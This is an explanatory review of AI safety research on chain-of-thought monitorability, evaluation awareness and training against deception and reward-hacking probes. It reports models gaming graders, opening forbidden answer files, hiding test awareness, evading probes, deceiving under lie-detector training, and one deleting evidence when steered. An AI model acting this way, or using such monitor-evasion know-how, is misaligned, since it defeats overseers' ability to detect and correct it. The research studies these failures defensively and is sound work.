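OpenAI made the same kind of mistake as Google but found less damage. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that some models' rewards had depended on their written reasoning. The company found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read these models, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough of this pressure would do damage and still aims to avoid the practice.

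*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, was fairly favourable. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

The two companies' results are compatible if the damage depends on how strong the pressure is and what it targets. A weak penalty may barely change the reasoning. A finding of no clear effect is also weaker evidence than Google's finding, because the tests may have missed a change.

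A penalty should also do less harm when a model can't complete the task without writing its plan down. As with the simple network and the film reviews, removing the sign would then remove the behaviour too. This protection weakens when a model can solve problems without written reasoning or control what its reasoning contains. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how training affects both abilities. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

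Developers can also overlook how much control a model already has over its chain of thought. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability that did not exist when Google released the model.

Training can put pressure on the reasoning without penalizing particular content. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list compressing the reasoning as one kind of training that can weaken its connection to what a model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a slower route. Developers read the reasoning to find hacks, fix the flaws that allowed them and train again. Hacks that the reasoning never mentions are more likely to be missed, so the process may select for them over many training runs even though no reward depends on the reasoning text.

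Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tried to reverse the damage by rewarding the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. This objective raises a statistical dependence, unlike a decorrelation penalty, which lowers one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It restored most or all of what monitors had lost. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe behaviour in models without such damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a post also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable*, note that the objective uses no monitor, so a model can't earn the reward by learning to evade one.

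## Can a language model be stopped from using signs that it is being tested?

Editing a language model's internal states while it runs can weaken its response to signs that it is being tested, but researchers have not shown that any model stopped using those signs altogether. The edits can also weaken other tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, so their effects are hard to interpret. No published experiment appears to penalize a language model's representation of test awareness during training.

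### Why good behaviour only in tests requires this information

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that somebody is testing it. A model that behaves well in a test but badly in an otherwise identical real situation must have some information about which one it is in.

A model needs little information about whether it is being tested to behave differently in tests. Suppose it misbehaves in none of its tests and in 10 percent of its real conversations. An observer who sees equal numbers of both, and guesses "real" when the model misbehaves and "test" otherwise, is right 55 percent of the time. A representation that reveals the setting with only 55 percent accuracy could therefore be enough for this behaviour.

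The parts of the fairness problem have counterparts here:

| | Fair hiring | Test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Gender | Whether the prompt comes from a test or from real use |
| Proxies | Hair length, hobbies | Multiple-choice format, implausible emails, a convenient gap in the logging |
| Pressure to use it | Groups have different base rates | Training rewards particular behaviour in situations that look like tests |
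| Goal | Same decision for the same qualifications | Same behaviour for the same request |

A useful comparison of a model's behavior in tests and in real use has to keep the request fixed and change only the signs of a test. Developers can't stop a model from using those signs by making it refuse equally often in both settings. If harmful requests are more common in tests, equal refusal rates would force the model to make errors, as in Zhao and Gordon's proof.

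Models seem to learn some of the signs of a test from ordinary text. Heidari and colleagues found that an early version of the open model Olmo 3, trained only to predict text, already represented test prompts differently from ordinary chats. Later training can make the model mention tests more often. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared three later stages of Olmo 3 in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. The model mentioned tests at a similar rate after the first two stages and substantially more often after reinforcement learning.

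### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

Activation steering edits a model's representation h at one or more layers while the model runs:

h ← h − αv

Here v is a direction associated with being tested, and α sets the strength of the edit. Researchers often find v by giving the model pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", and averaging the differences between the resulting representations.

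Hua and colleagues tried to stop a model from acting on signs that it was being tested in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues describe the experiment in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026.) Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, optional notes in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Steering the model to act as if it were deployed reduced the type hints, even when a cue to the evaluation remained in the prompt, according to Feng and colleagues. But the experimenters had trained in both the cue and the response, so the result is weaker evidence about models that learn cues on their own.

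### What happened when Anthropic suppressed test awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports steering experiments on a commercial model. The main test used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give a model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. One prompt describes a compliance scan that will expose the model's misconduct and a way for the model to delete the evidence first without leaving a log.

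Anthropic inhibited 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts. The table shows the results on the honeypots and on two other tests.

| Test | Unedited model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
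| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting ten random features reduced these mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that the misbehaviour didn't come merely from disturbing the network.

The control has gaps, though. Anthropic matched the strength of the random features to that of the other ten features, but not to that of the four directions from prompt pairs. It also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effects that kept the output coherent, and 9 percent was the highest of 14 results.

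With some directions inhibited, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on the honeypots more often than the previous model, Sonnet 4, which did so about 11 percent of the time. The final version never exceeded that rate when directions were inhibited. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because of test awareness, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

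One transcript suggests that the model can use test cues without mentioning them. Given the chance to delete the evidence, the unedited model refused without mentioning a test. With a testing direction inhibited, the model deleted the files. But the edited model also skipped the reasoning about right and wrong that usually precedes such an act, so the edit may simply have impaired its reasoning.

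The model could use test cues without planning to deceive anyone. Anthropic notes that recognizing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Random edits had similar effects in a later model

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and got a less clear result. In simulated conversations run by an automated auditor, inhibiting test awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Intervening on random features had similar but weaker effects. Anthropic infers that some, but probably not all, of the increase came from pushing the model into unfamiliar internal states.

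Results on other tests varied. Some of the edits slightly increased misaligned actions in a blackmail scenario, while random edits did not. Two other scenarios showed no change. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving users, some edits made the model behave worse and others better, but random edits sometimes changed the scores just as much.

Anthropic's 2026 models show more test awareness, but its effect on behaviour remains uncertain. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal states largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model, Anthropic had a judge rate readouts of the model's internal states. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the rating indicated that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared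 with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the published evidence on this model is thinner and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Estimating this would require comparing the model's choices with and without the awareness.

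### The edit can also remove refusal

Feng and colleagues looked for the source of these side effects in QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They edited individual neurons, each of which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the representation:

1. Collect reasoning texts in which the model mentions a test, and mark the sentences that do so.
2. Compare each neuron's average activity in those sentences with its average in the rest of the same texts.
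3. Select the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences, relative to how much each neuron varies.
4. While the model runs, hold each selected neuron at its average from the unmarked sentences.

Editing selected neurons in QwQ-32B and three versions of Olmo 3 reduced the share of responses that mentioned tests from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent, depending on the model, to at most 1.4 percent. Editing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Editing neurons selected on one set of prompts also suppressed mentions on other sets, so the models seem to process different cues partly through the same mechanism.

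But QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, including in responses that would not have mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that losing the written mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals. They then changed the edit to leave refusal alone. If Δ is the change that the edit makes to a layer's output and r is a direction of length 1 that promotes refusal, they applied

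Δ − (Δ · r)r

instead of Δ. Mentions of tests stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned. The neurons had therefore been promoting refusal directly, as well as supporting test awareness. The remaining drop could come from weaker unspoken awareness or from other side effects.

This weakens Anthropic's case that its own directions measured test awareness. Anthropic thought the directions were unlikely to encode good behaviour as well, because the prompt pairs and feature labels referred to tests or fiction and not to ethics. But Feng and colleagues also selected their neurons using sentences about tests. Only 3 of the 147 sentences explicitly mentioned refusing, yet the neurons promoted refusal.

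Feng and colleagues tested whether unspoken awareness also fell, using a probe that distinguished test-related text from deployment text with an area under the curve of 0.81. Editing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score, measured before the model had written anything, by 1.98. Editing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so much of the drop may be unrelated to test awareness.

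### Why a penalty during training is a different experiment

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can't adapt to it. A penalty changes the weights, and training then favours any useful cue that the penalty doesn't cover. In the hiring example, the model came to rely on proxies in this way, and after Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, a model used shortcuts without mentioning them. So even a successful steering experiment doesn't predict what a penalty would do.

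Many possible cues can reveal a test, which makes it harder to stop a model from using them. Suppose a prompt contains five independent cues, each of which correctly distinguishes a test from real use 70 percent of the time. A majority vote among them is right 84 percent of the time. If a penalty stops the model from using two of them, a majority vote among the other three is still right 78 percent of the time.

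Consistency training is the closest published method. It rewards a model for responding alike to related prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, from 2026, gives a general form of the loss, which for test cues would be

average of d(f(x with the cue), f(x without it))

where x is a request, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures the difference between the two results. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies such penalties to hidden states and attention weights, to make models resist attacks such as misleading personas.

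Each pair contains the same request with and without the cue, so this method avoids the problem of different base rates. But it only covers the cues that developers think to include. Its loss also measures only whether the behaviour is consistent, not whether it is right, so a model that helps with a harmful request in both cases has a loss of zero. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) suggests checking in advance how strongly agreement correlates with misalignment.

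### Training can remove the mentions and leave the recognition

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to stop mentioning tests but didn't try to stop it from recognizing them, because they wanted to measure its unspoken awareness. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them. Then they trained it on examples edited to keep the symbol in the answer but remove any discussion of tests from the reasoning.

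The table shows results for three benchmarks and for WildChat, a collection of real conversations. All figures are percentages of responses. The trained model's system prompt described it as a member of the invented family.

| Prompts | Original model mentions a test question | Trained model mentions one | Trained model adds § | Adds § when told it is not a test | Adds § when steered towards deployment |
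|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 | 17.0 | 99.7 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.0 | 20.0 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH | 44.5 | 11.0 | 63.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| WildChat | 7.5 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Mentions fell by at least half in each case, but the symbol still appeared on nearly every MMLU and TruthfulQA question. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large drop in test awareness. A penalty on mentions alone might not have this result, because the training also rewarded the model for adding the symbol, and so for continuing to recognize tests.

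The last column shows the effect of the direction that Hua and colleagues had used for steering. This direction nearly eliminated the symbol on WildChat but left it on nine in ten MMLU questions, where the format is a strong cue that the model is being tested. Telling the model that the interaction was not an evaluation worked much better.

The symbol is also an imperfect label because it tracked the cues that made the original model recognize a test question, but not the model's suspicions about the intent behind a request. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model mentioned such suspicions in 14 percent of responses, while the trained model added the symbol in only 5 percent.

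### Does a lower reading mean less awareness?

Fairness researchers usually know which group each person belongs to, while developers may know which prompts came from a test but not which ones the model recognized as tests. A model can treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and a real user may be testing it. Asking the model afterwards changes the input, so its answer doesn't show what it recognized before.

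Asking a model whether it was tested and counting its unprompted mentions of tests can also give different results. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 percent for Opus 4.6. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, as Donnelly and colleagues report. By contrast, in the institute's earlier comparison, in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 16.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4, but was no better than previous models at identifying tests when asked.

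Probes don't settle whether a model recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used Hua and colleagues' prompt pairs to build probes for six open models. At the best layer, each probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats with an area under the curve above 0.7. But the probes' scores barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer. Test prompts and ordinary chats also differ in topic and format, so the probes may partly have measured those differences.

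Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol to check several detection methods just before the model began its reasoning. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten probes had a median area under the curve of 0.661, and the best of 22 readouts that translate internal states into likely words reached 0.717. Hua and colleagues' direction scored 0.485, no better than guessing, although steering along it changed how often the symbol appeared. A penalty based on any of these methods would therefore have targeted a poor measure of awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

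### Should a model ignore every sign of a test?

Test awareness may consist of several things that need different treatment. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), larger models rely less on the format of a prompt and more on its context. Removing the features of a familiar benchmark would then do less to hide a test from them. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that an overall suppression rate is a poor target, because different beliefs about a test's purpose affect behaviour differently.

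Some signs of a test are also legitimate reasons for caution. An implausible story may come from an evaluator or from someone trying to manipulate the model. Anthropic says that if a real situation seems outlandish, it is safer for the model to raise doubts than to play along with something potentially harmful. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering the model against test awareness made it more willing to cooperate with misuse, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The model may have been behaving well because it recognized tests, or the steering may have made it less suspicious of harmful requests in general.

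## Do penalties on deception probes make language models more honest?

Penalties on deception probes can make language models more honest, at least on the benchmarks researchers have tried. In the most direct experiment, a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. But training against a probe can lower the probe's score without improving the model's behaviour, so a low probe score after such training is poor evidence of honesty. The outcome depends on how developers apply the penalty during training and whether they keep refitting the probe.

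### A model has to know what is false

A hiring model can judge skill without information about an applicant's gender, but a language model can't be reliably honest without information about what is false. If a user asks about two medicines that are dangerous to take together, the model has to represent that danger to avoid calling them safe. A penalty that erased the difference between true and false statements from the model's representations would leave it unable to choose the true ones.

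Researchers train a deception probe on representations of honest and deceptive answers, then apply it to answers the model writes itself. The probe therefore detects signs of the model's own deception, whereas a gender probe detects a fact about someone else. If the model stops lying, those signs should disappear and the probe's score should fall, without the model having to hide or forget anything.

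In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for harmful requests. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that it is harmful, so developers should penalize the harmful answer and not the recognition.

A new probe that can still distinguish honest from deceptive text is a good sign here, provided that the model's behaviour has also improved. This common test had the opposite meaning in the fairness experiments, where a new probe that could still recover gender meant that removal had failed.

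### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose a model lies with probability q, its lies get a probe score of s, and its honest answers score 0. The expected score is q · s, and a small change to the model's weights alters it by about

s · (change in q) + q · (change in s)

The expected score, q × s, falls if the model lies less, which lowers q, or if it tells the same lies but represents them differently, which lowers s. With q = 0.5 and s = 2, the expected score is 1, and halving either number reduces it to 0.5, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell which one changed.

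A reward penalty subtracts the probe's score from the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Because the penalty affects which responses training favours, it works through the first term.

A loss penalty adds the probe's score to the training loss. Training differentiates through the probe to calculate how each activation, a number in the model's internal representation, should change to lower the score, so the penalty acts directly on the activations. It can still change behaviour, because later layers use the same activations to choose the next word. Moving them towards states that usually accompany honest answers may produce an honest answer, but the penalty can also fall without any change in the answer.

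Fel and colleagues derive both terms for penalties of this kind and point out that a reward penalty does not hold the score s fixed. The same weights produce the text and the activations, so a given lie's score can drift during training. If a lie's score falls, it also earns more reward.

### Frozen probes and refitted probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used a loss penalty as their only signal for better behaviour. For each token the model writes, with representation h, probe k computes

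z_k(h) = w_k · φ(h) + b_k

and a positive result indicates the unwanted property. For a linear probe, φ(h) is simply h. For a nonlinear probe, it is the output of a small extra layer. The penalty for a token is the sum over all probes of

max(0, 1 + z_k(h))

A score of 0.5 costs 1.5, a score of −0.4 costs 0.6, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. Training minimizes

average penalty + β · KL

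where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary conversations. This term is there to preserve the model's other abilities.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. Training updates the model to lower the objective, with the probes held fixed.
3. The researchers run a fixed set of labelled examples through the updated model and train the probes a little further on the new representations.

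With frozen probes, the researchers skip the third step. Suppose each representation is a single number h, with h = −1 for honest answers and h = 1 for deceptive ones, and the frozen probe's score is h. If training lowers every representation by 3, deceptive answers move to −2 and the penalty disappears, even though the model still writes the same answers. A refitted probe would move its boundary to −3, halfway between honest and deceptive answers, and deceptive answers would score 1 again.

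A refitted probe resembles the adversary in adversarial removal and can lag behind the model in the same way. But an adversary's penalty is lowest when the labelled groups are indistinguishable. The probe's penalty can be zero even if the labelled examples remain fully distinguishable, as long as the probe classifies the model's own answers as honest.

Libon and colleagues compared the effects of frozen and refitted probes on harmfulness in Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B edited to stop refusing, both of which comply with many harmful requests. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitted probes reduced harmfulness substantially, with little change in the models' general abilities. When Fel and colleagues later ran the refitted method, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.16 for Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 for Llama.

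However, explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of the trained models' responses to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, particularly from Mistral, were garbled. The penalty discourages harmful answers but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

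### Honesty under pressure

In their honesty experiment, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. The probes learned from examples in which a model had followed instructions to lie or to be honest. They tested the model on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's stated beliefs with its answers under pressure. An answer is dishonest if it contradicts the stated belief.

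The original model scored 0.47. Training against one refitted linear probe raised the score to 0.63. Training against several probes at once, any of which could flag a token, raised it to 0.70 with nonlinear probes and 0.75 with linear ones. The model kept its general abilities, and its answers stayed coherent and relevant. In one prompt, a user demanded a forceful article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. The original model wrote it, while the trained model replied that the evidence that the animal existed was overwhelming.

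This is good evidence of a real change, because the penalty used examples of lying on instruction and the test involved a different kind of pressure. The size of the change is less certain. The test had only 100 prompts, so chance could move a score by about five points, and the differences between the probe types may be partly noise. The researchers also chose the version of each model with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95 percent of their general ability, which inflates the results. MASK also relies on the model's stated beliefs, so it would miss a lie if the model misreported its belief too.

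### The original probe can fail while a new one works

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes. The table gives these probes' area under the curve on held-out labelled text.

| | Mistral, harmful text | Llama, harmful text | Qwen, dishonest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

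The models had clearly not lost the distinction. But the researchers supplied the text for this test, and it came from the same source as the training examples. A probe could do well on that text and still miss the lies that the trained model continues to tell.

The original probe did much worse when Fel and colleagues tested it in the harmfulness setting. Within 50 updates of training with the loss penalty, its area under the curve fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used in the penalty. New probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe scored 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A developer could therefore keep monitoring the model, but only by training a new probe on labelled examples.

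Fel and colleagues proposed a reward penalty instead. A frozen copy of the original model processes the trained model's text, and the copy's activations are scored using a difference-of-means direction, which is the average representation of harmful answers minus that of safe ones. Training can change the text but not how the frozen copy represents it.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
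|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, loss penalty with refitted probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, loss penalty with refitted probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

Training with the frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers and left the original probe nearly intact, but the models also refused more safe requests. Fel and colleagues picked the least harmful versions that answered at least 80 percent of safe requests, and the Mistral version answered exactly 80 percent. After much longer training, the models produced moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy also scored as harmless.

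The two methods in the table differ in more than how the penalty reaches the model, so Fel and colleagues ran two further checks. When they used the same probe as a reward, without differentiating through it, the original probe's score stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. When they added a loss penalty to a version of the training that scored text with the frozen copy, the original probe's score fell to 0.67 for Mistral (a drop of 0.15) and to 0.74 for Llama (a drop of 0.10). Differentiating through the probe therefore seems to be what damages it, although each result comes from a single training run.

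A frozen copy is better suited to detecting harmful answers than lies. The harm in an answer is in its text, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the trained model believes, and the frozen copy processes only what that model wrote. If the trained model has learned something new and then denies it, the copy may be unable to recognize the denial as false.

### Reward hacking over longer training

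Reward hacking is easier to study than lying because researchers can check directly whether it happened. It also resembles deception, since a model that tampers with its tests makes a failed solution look like a success.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) compared the two routes over 720 training steps. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote code that a flawed grader evaluated. The model could pass, for example, by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The researchers built their monitors beforehand from synthetic examples of hacking and kept them frozen. Besides a linear probe and a difference-of-means score, they used a small network that summarizes the history of the model's activations and gives each token a hacking score. One version of this network converts the score to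 a probability, and the other uses a plain linear score.

| Route | Monitor | Runs in which hacking stayed low |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | History network, probability | 3 of 3 |
| Reward | Linear probe | 3 of 3 |
| Loss | History network, probability | 0 of 3 |
| Loss | History network, linear score | 2 of 3 |
| Loss | Linear probe | 0 of 3 |
| Loss | Difference of means | 0 of 3 |

Both successful reward penalties also led to more honest solutions on new problems than ordinary training did. A reward penalty that used a difference-of-means monitor failed. The monitor flagged ordinary text too, and the researchers stopped the run at step 90, after the reward had dropped to zero.

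The loss penalty kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps with either version of the history network. An experiment that ended there would not have shown the later failures.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of applying the penalty through the loss rather than the reward, because the two penalties also treated successful hacks differently. When the monitor flagged much of a response, the reward penalty removed the bonus for passing the tests. Under the loss penalty, a hack still earned its full reward, and training favoured hacks that the monitor scored low.

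At step 720, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran 278 known hacking responses through the trained models. After a loss penalty, none of the monitors flagged any of them at their original thresholds, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low. After a reward penalty, the monitors still flagged nearly all of them. The information had not disappeared after the loss penalty, because the history network that gave probabilities still ranked hacking tokens above ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of at least 0.992. Training had lowered all the scores, so a new threshold might have made the monitors flag these responses again.

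Fel and colleagues found that the way the penalty was applied made less difference to behaviour on another task. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target, and a file it was forbidden to open contained the answer. Under ordinary training, the model opened the file in 15 percent of attempts at first and in every attempt within ten updates. Penalizing a probe-based score almost eliminated this cheating and raised honest solutions to between 96 and 98 percent, whether or not training differentiated through the score. Penalizing a random direction had no effect. On a chess task not used in training, the models trained with the probe penalty opened a forbidden file at most 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the original model.

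The original probe again remained fairly accurate under only one of the routes. By update 150, its balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 when training differentiated through the score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 otherwise. "Honest" also has a limited meaning in this experiment. The prompt gave a range for the target, and the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could learn this pattern and score well without opening the file, and a penalty on opening files would not discourage this shortcut.

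A reward penalty also has to be large enough to make hacking unprofitable. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and ψ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1. If the monitor gives a shortcut a score of 1, a λ of 0.5 still leaves it with a reward of 0.5, which is better than the 0 for an honest failure. With λ at 10, the same shortcut earns −9. Without a penalty, cheating accounted for 82 to 91 percent of passing solutions. A λ of 2 or 10 cut this to between 1 and 5 percent, while a λ of 0.5 left it at 81 percent. The prompts explicitly allowed shortcuts, so the cheating rates don't reflect normal use.

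Despite these successes, reward penalties are not always safe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each experiment with ten random seeds, and most runs with a simple probe penalty on a coding task still learned to hack. The models first found hacks that the probe had always missed. Later, their representations shifted so that the probe missed more, so a reward penalty can alter representations too. Dropping flagged responses from training prevented this shift, but some models still learned hacks that the probe missed.

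The probes' training examples may explain much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu, trained their probes on examples of the kind of hacking they wanted to prevent, taken from similar tasks, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their simple probe on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own coding task, it suppressed hacking much better. Developers can train a probe this way only for misbehaviour they already know about.

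### The same low score with little hacking or a lot

Models trained in the same setup can behave very differently and still all have low monitor scores. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The easiest hack was to write code that just returned the visible test's expected answer.

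Their main monitor used the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. It cut the reasoning short, asked for an answer at that point and checked whether it matched the final one. A model that plans to copy the expected answer can commit to it immediately, so early agreement is suspicious. One version cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it only after the first quarter. The researchers penalized responses that scored above the average for the same problem and trained three models with each version, changing only the random seed.

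| Monitor | Median score at the end, all three runs | Share of responses that hacked, each run |
|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| One cut | 0 | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |

Across the two versions, runs with a median score of zero therefore had hacking rates from 0.094 to 0.938. The average score was no better a guide to hacking. With one cut, the run that hacked most had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

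The models that hacked learned to begin with generic planning and filler, which delayed the answer until after the cut. Even in the better runs, a model that had not switched to hacking by the end of training might have done so if training had continued.

Zhou and Tao also tested an activation probe, and all three of its runs hacked in more than 95 percent of responses, but the probe was implemented incorrectly. It had achieved an area under the curve of 0.775 on representations from the end of the model's code. During training, however, the software first appended a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, together with the answer "Yes", and applied the probe after that. At that position, the score was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so there was almost nothing to penalize. These runs therefore don't show what a working probe penalty would have done, but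 they do show that a broken monitor can produce a low score. In every case, the researchers needed the hidden tests to see how the model was behaving.

### Lie detectors that help people label answers

Developers can also use the probe to help people judge answers, without including it in the loss or the reward formula. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this approach in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using about 65,000 pairs of honest and deceptive answers. Each deceptive answer contradicted facts given earlier in the conversation. For example, a company's assistant denied an incident recorded in its own log.

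They assumed that ordinary labellers prefer a convincing lie and that experts prefer the truth but are too expensive to check everything. A linear probe trained on 5 percent of the data decides which answers go to the experts. In the simulation, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the labeller prefers a lie of value R over the honest answer is

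e^R / (e^R + e^1)

which is 73 percent for an undetected lie and 12 percent for a detected one.

If the probe catches a share d of all lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

The average lie is worth less than honesty, which is worth 1, once the probe catches more than a third of lies. But if the model learns which lies the probe misses, it can tell only those, and each is worth 2, so its best strategy is still to lie undetected.

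Whether a model learns that strategy depends on the training method. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers, some models ended up deceiving in more than 85 percent of cases. A more sensitive probe, or a stronger KL penalty for moving away from the original model, produced honest models. With direct preference optimization, which trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs so that it explores less, deception stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of probe accuracy.

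Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. When the probe caught 99 percent of the lies in the data, undetected lies made up 34 percent of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14 percent from one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14 percent is still high. If the probe had also caught 99 percent of the trained model's lies, undetected lies would have been at most 1 percent of its answers, even if every answer were a lie. So the trained models' lies must have been much harder to detect than those in the data.

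The method also required much more expert work when the probe's training data came from a different task. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of lies, the original probe wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of honest answers from Qwen 32B. A probe trained on MASK wrongly flagged at least 43 percent, and an expert would have to look at each one.

### Should developers train on these signals at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz opened this dispute in March 2025 with a post called "The Most Forbidden Technique". According to Libon and colleagues, Mowshowitz holds that developers should never use interpretability signals for training. The worry is that a model may learn to evade the tools developers need to audit it, without behaving any better. Ghosh and Nachman found a similar problem in a physics experiment, where training a classifier to ignore a known difference between simulations removed evidence of an error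 but left the error in place.

On the other side, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said in the title of a February 2026 post that it is reasonable to research the use of model internals in training. Libon and colleagues agree that both the benefits and the risks should be studied experimentally. They see their results as evidence against a blanket ban of the practice, because honesty improved and new probes still worked.

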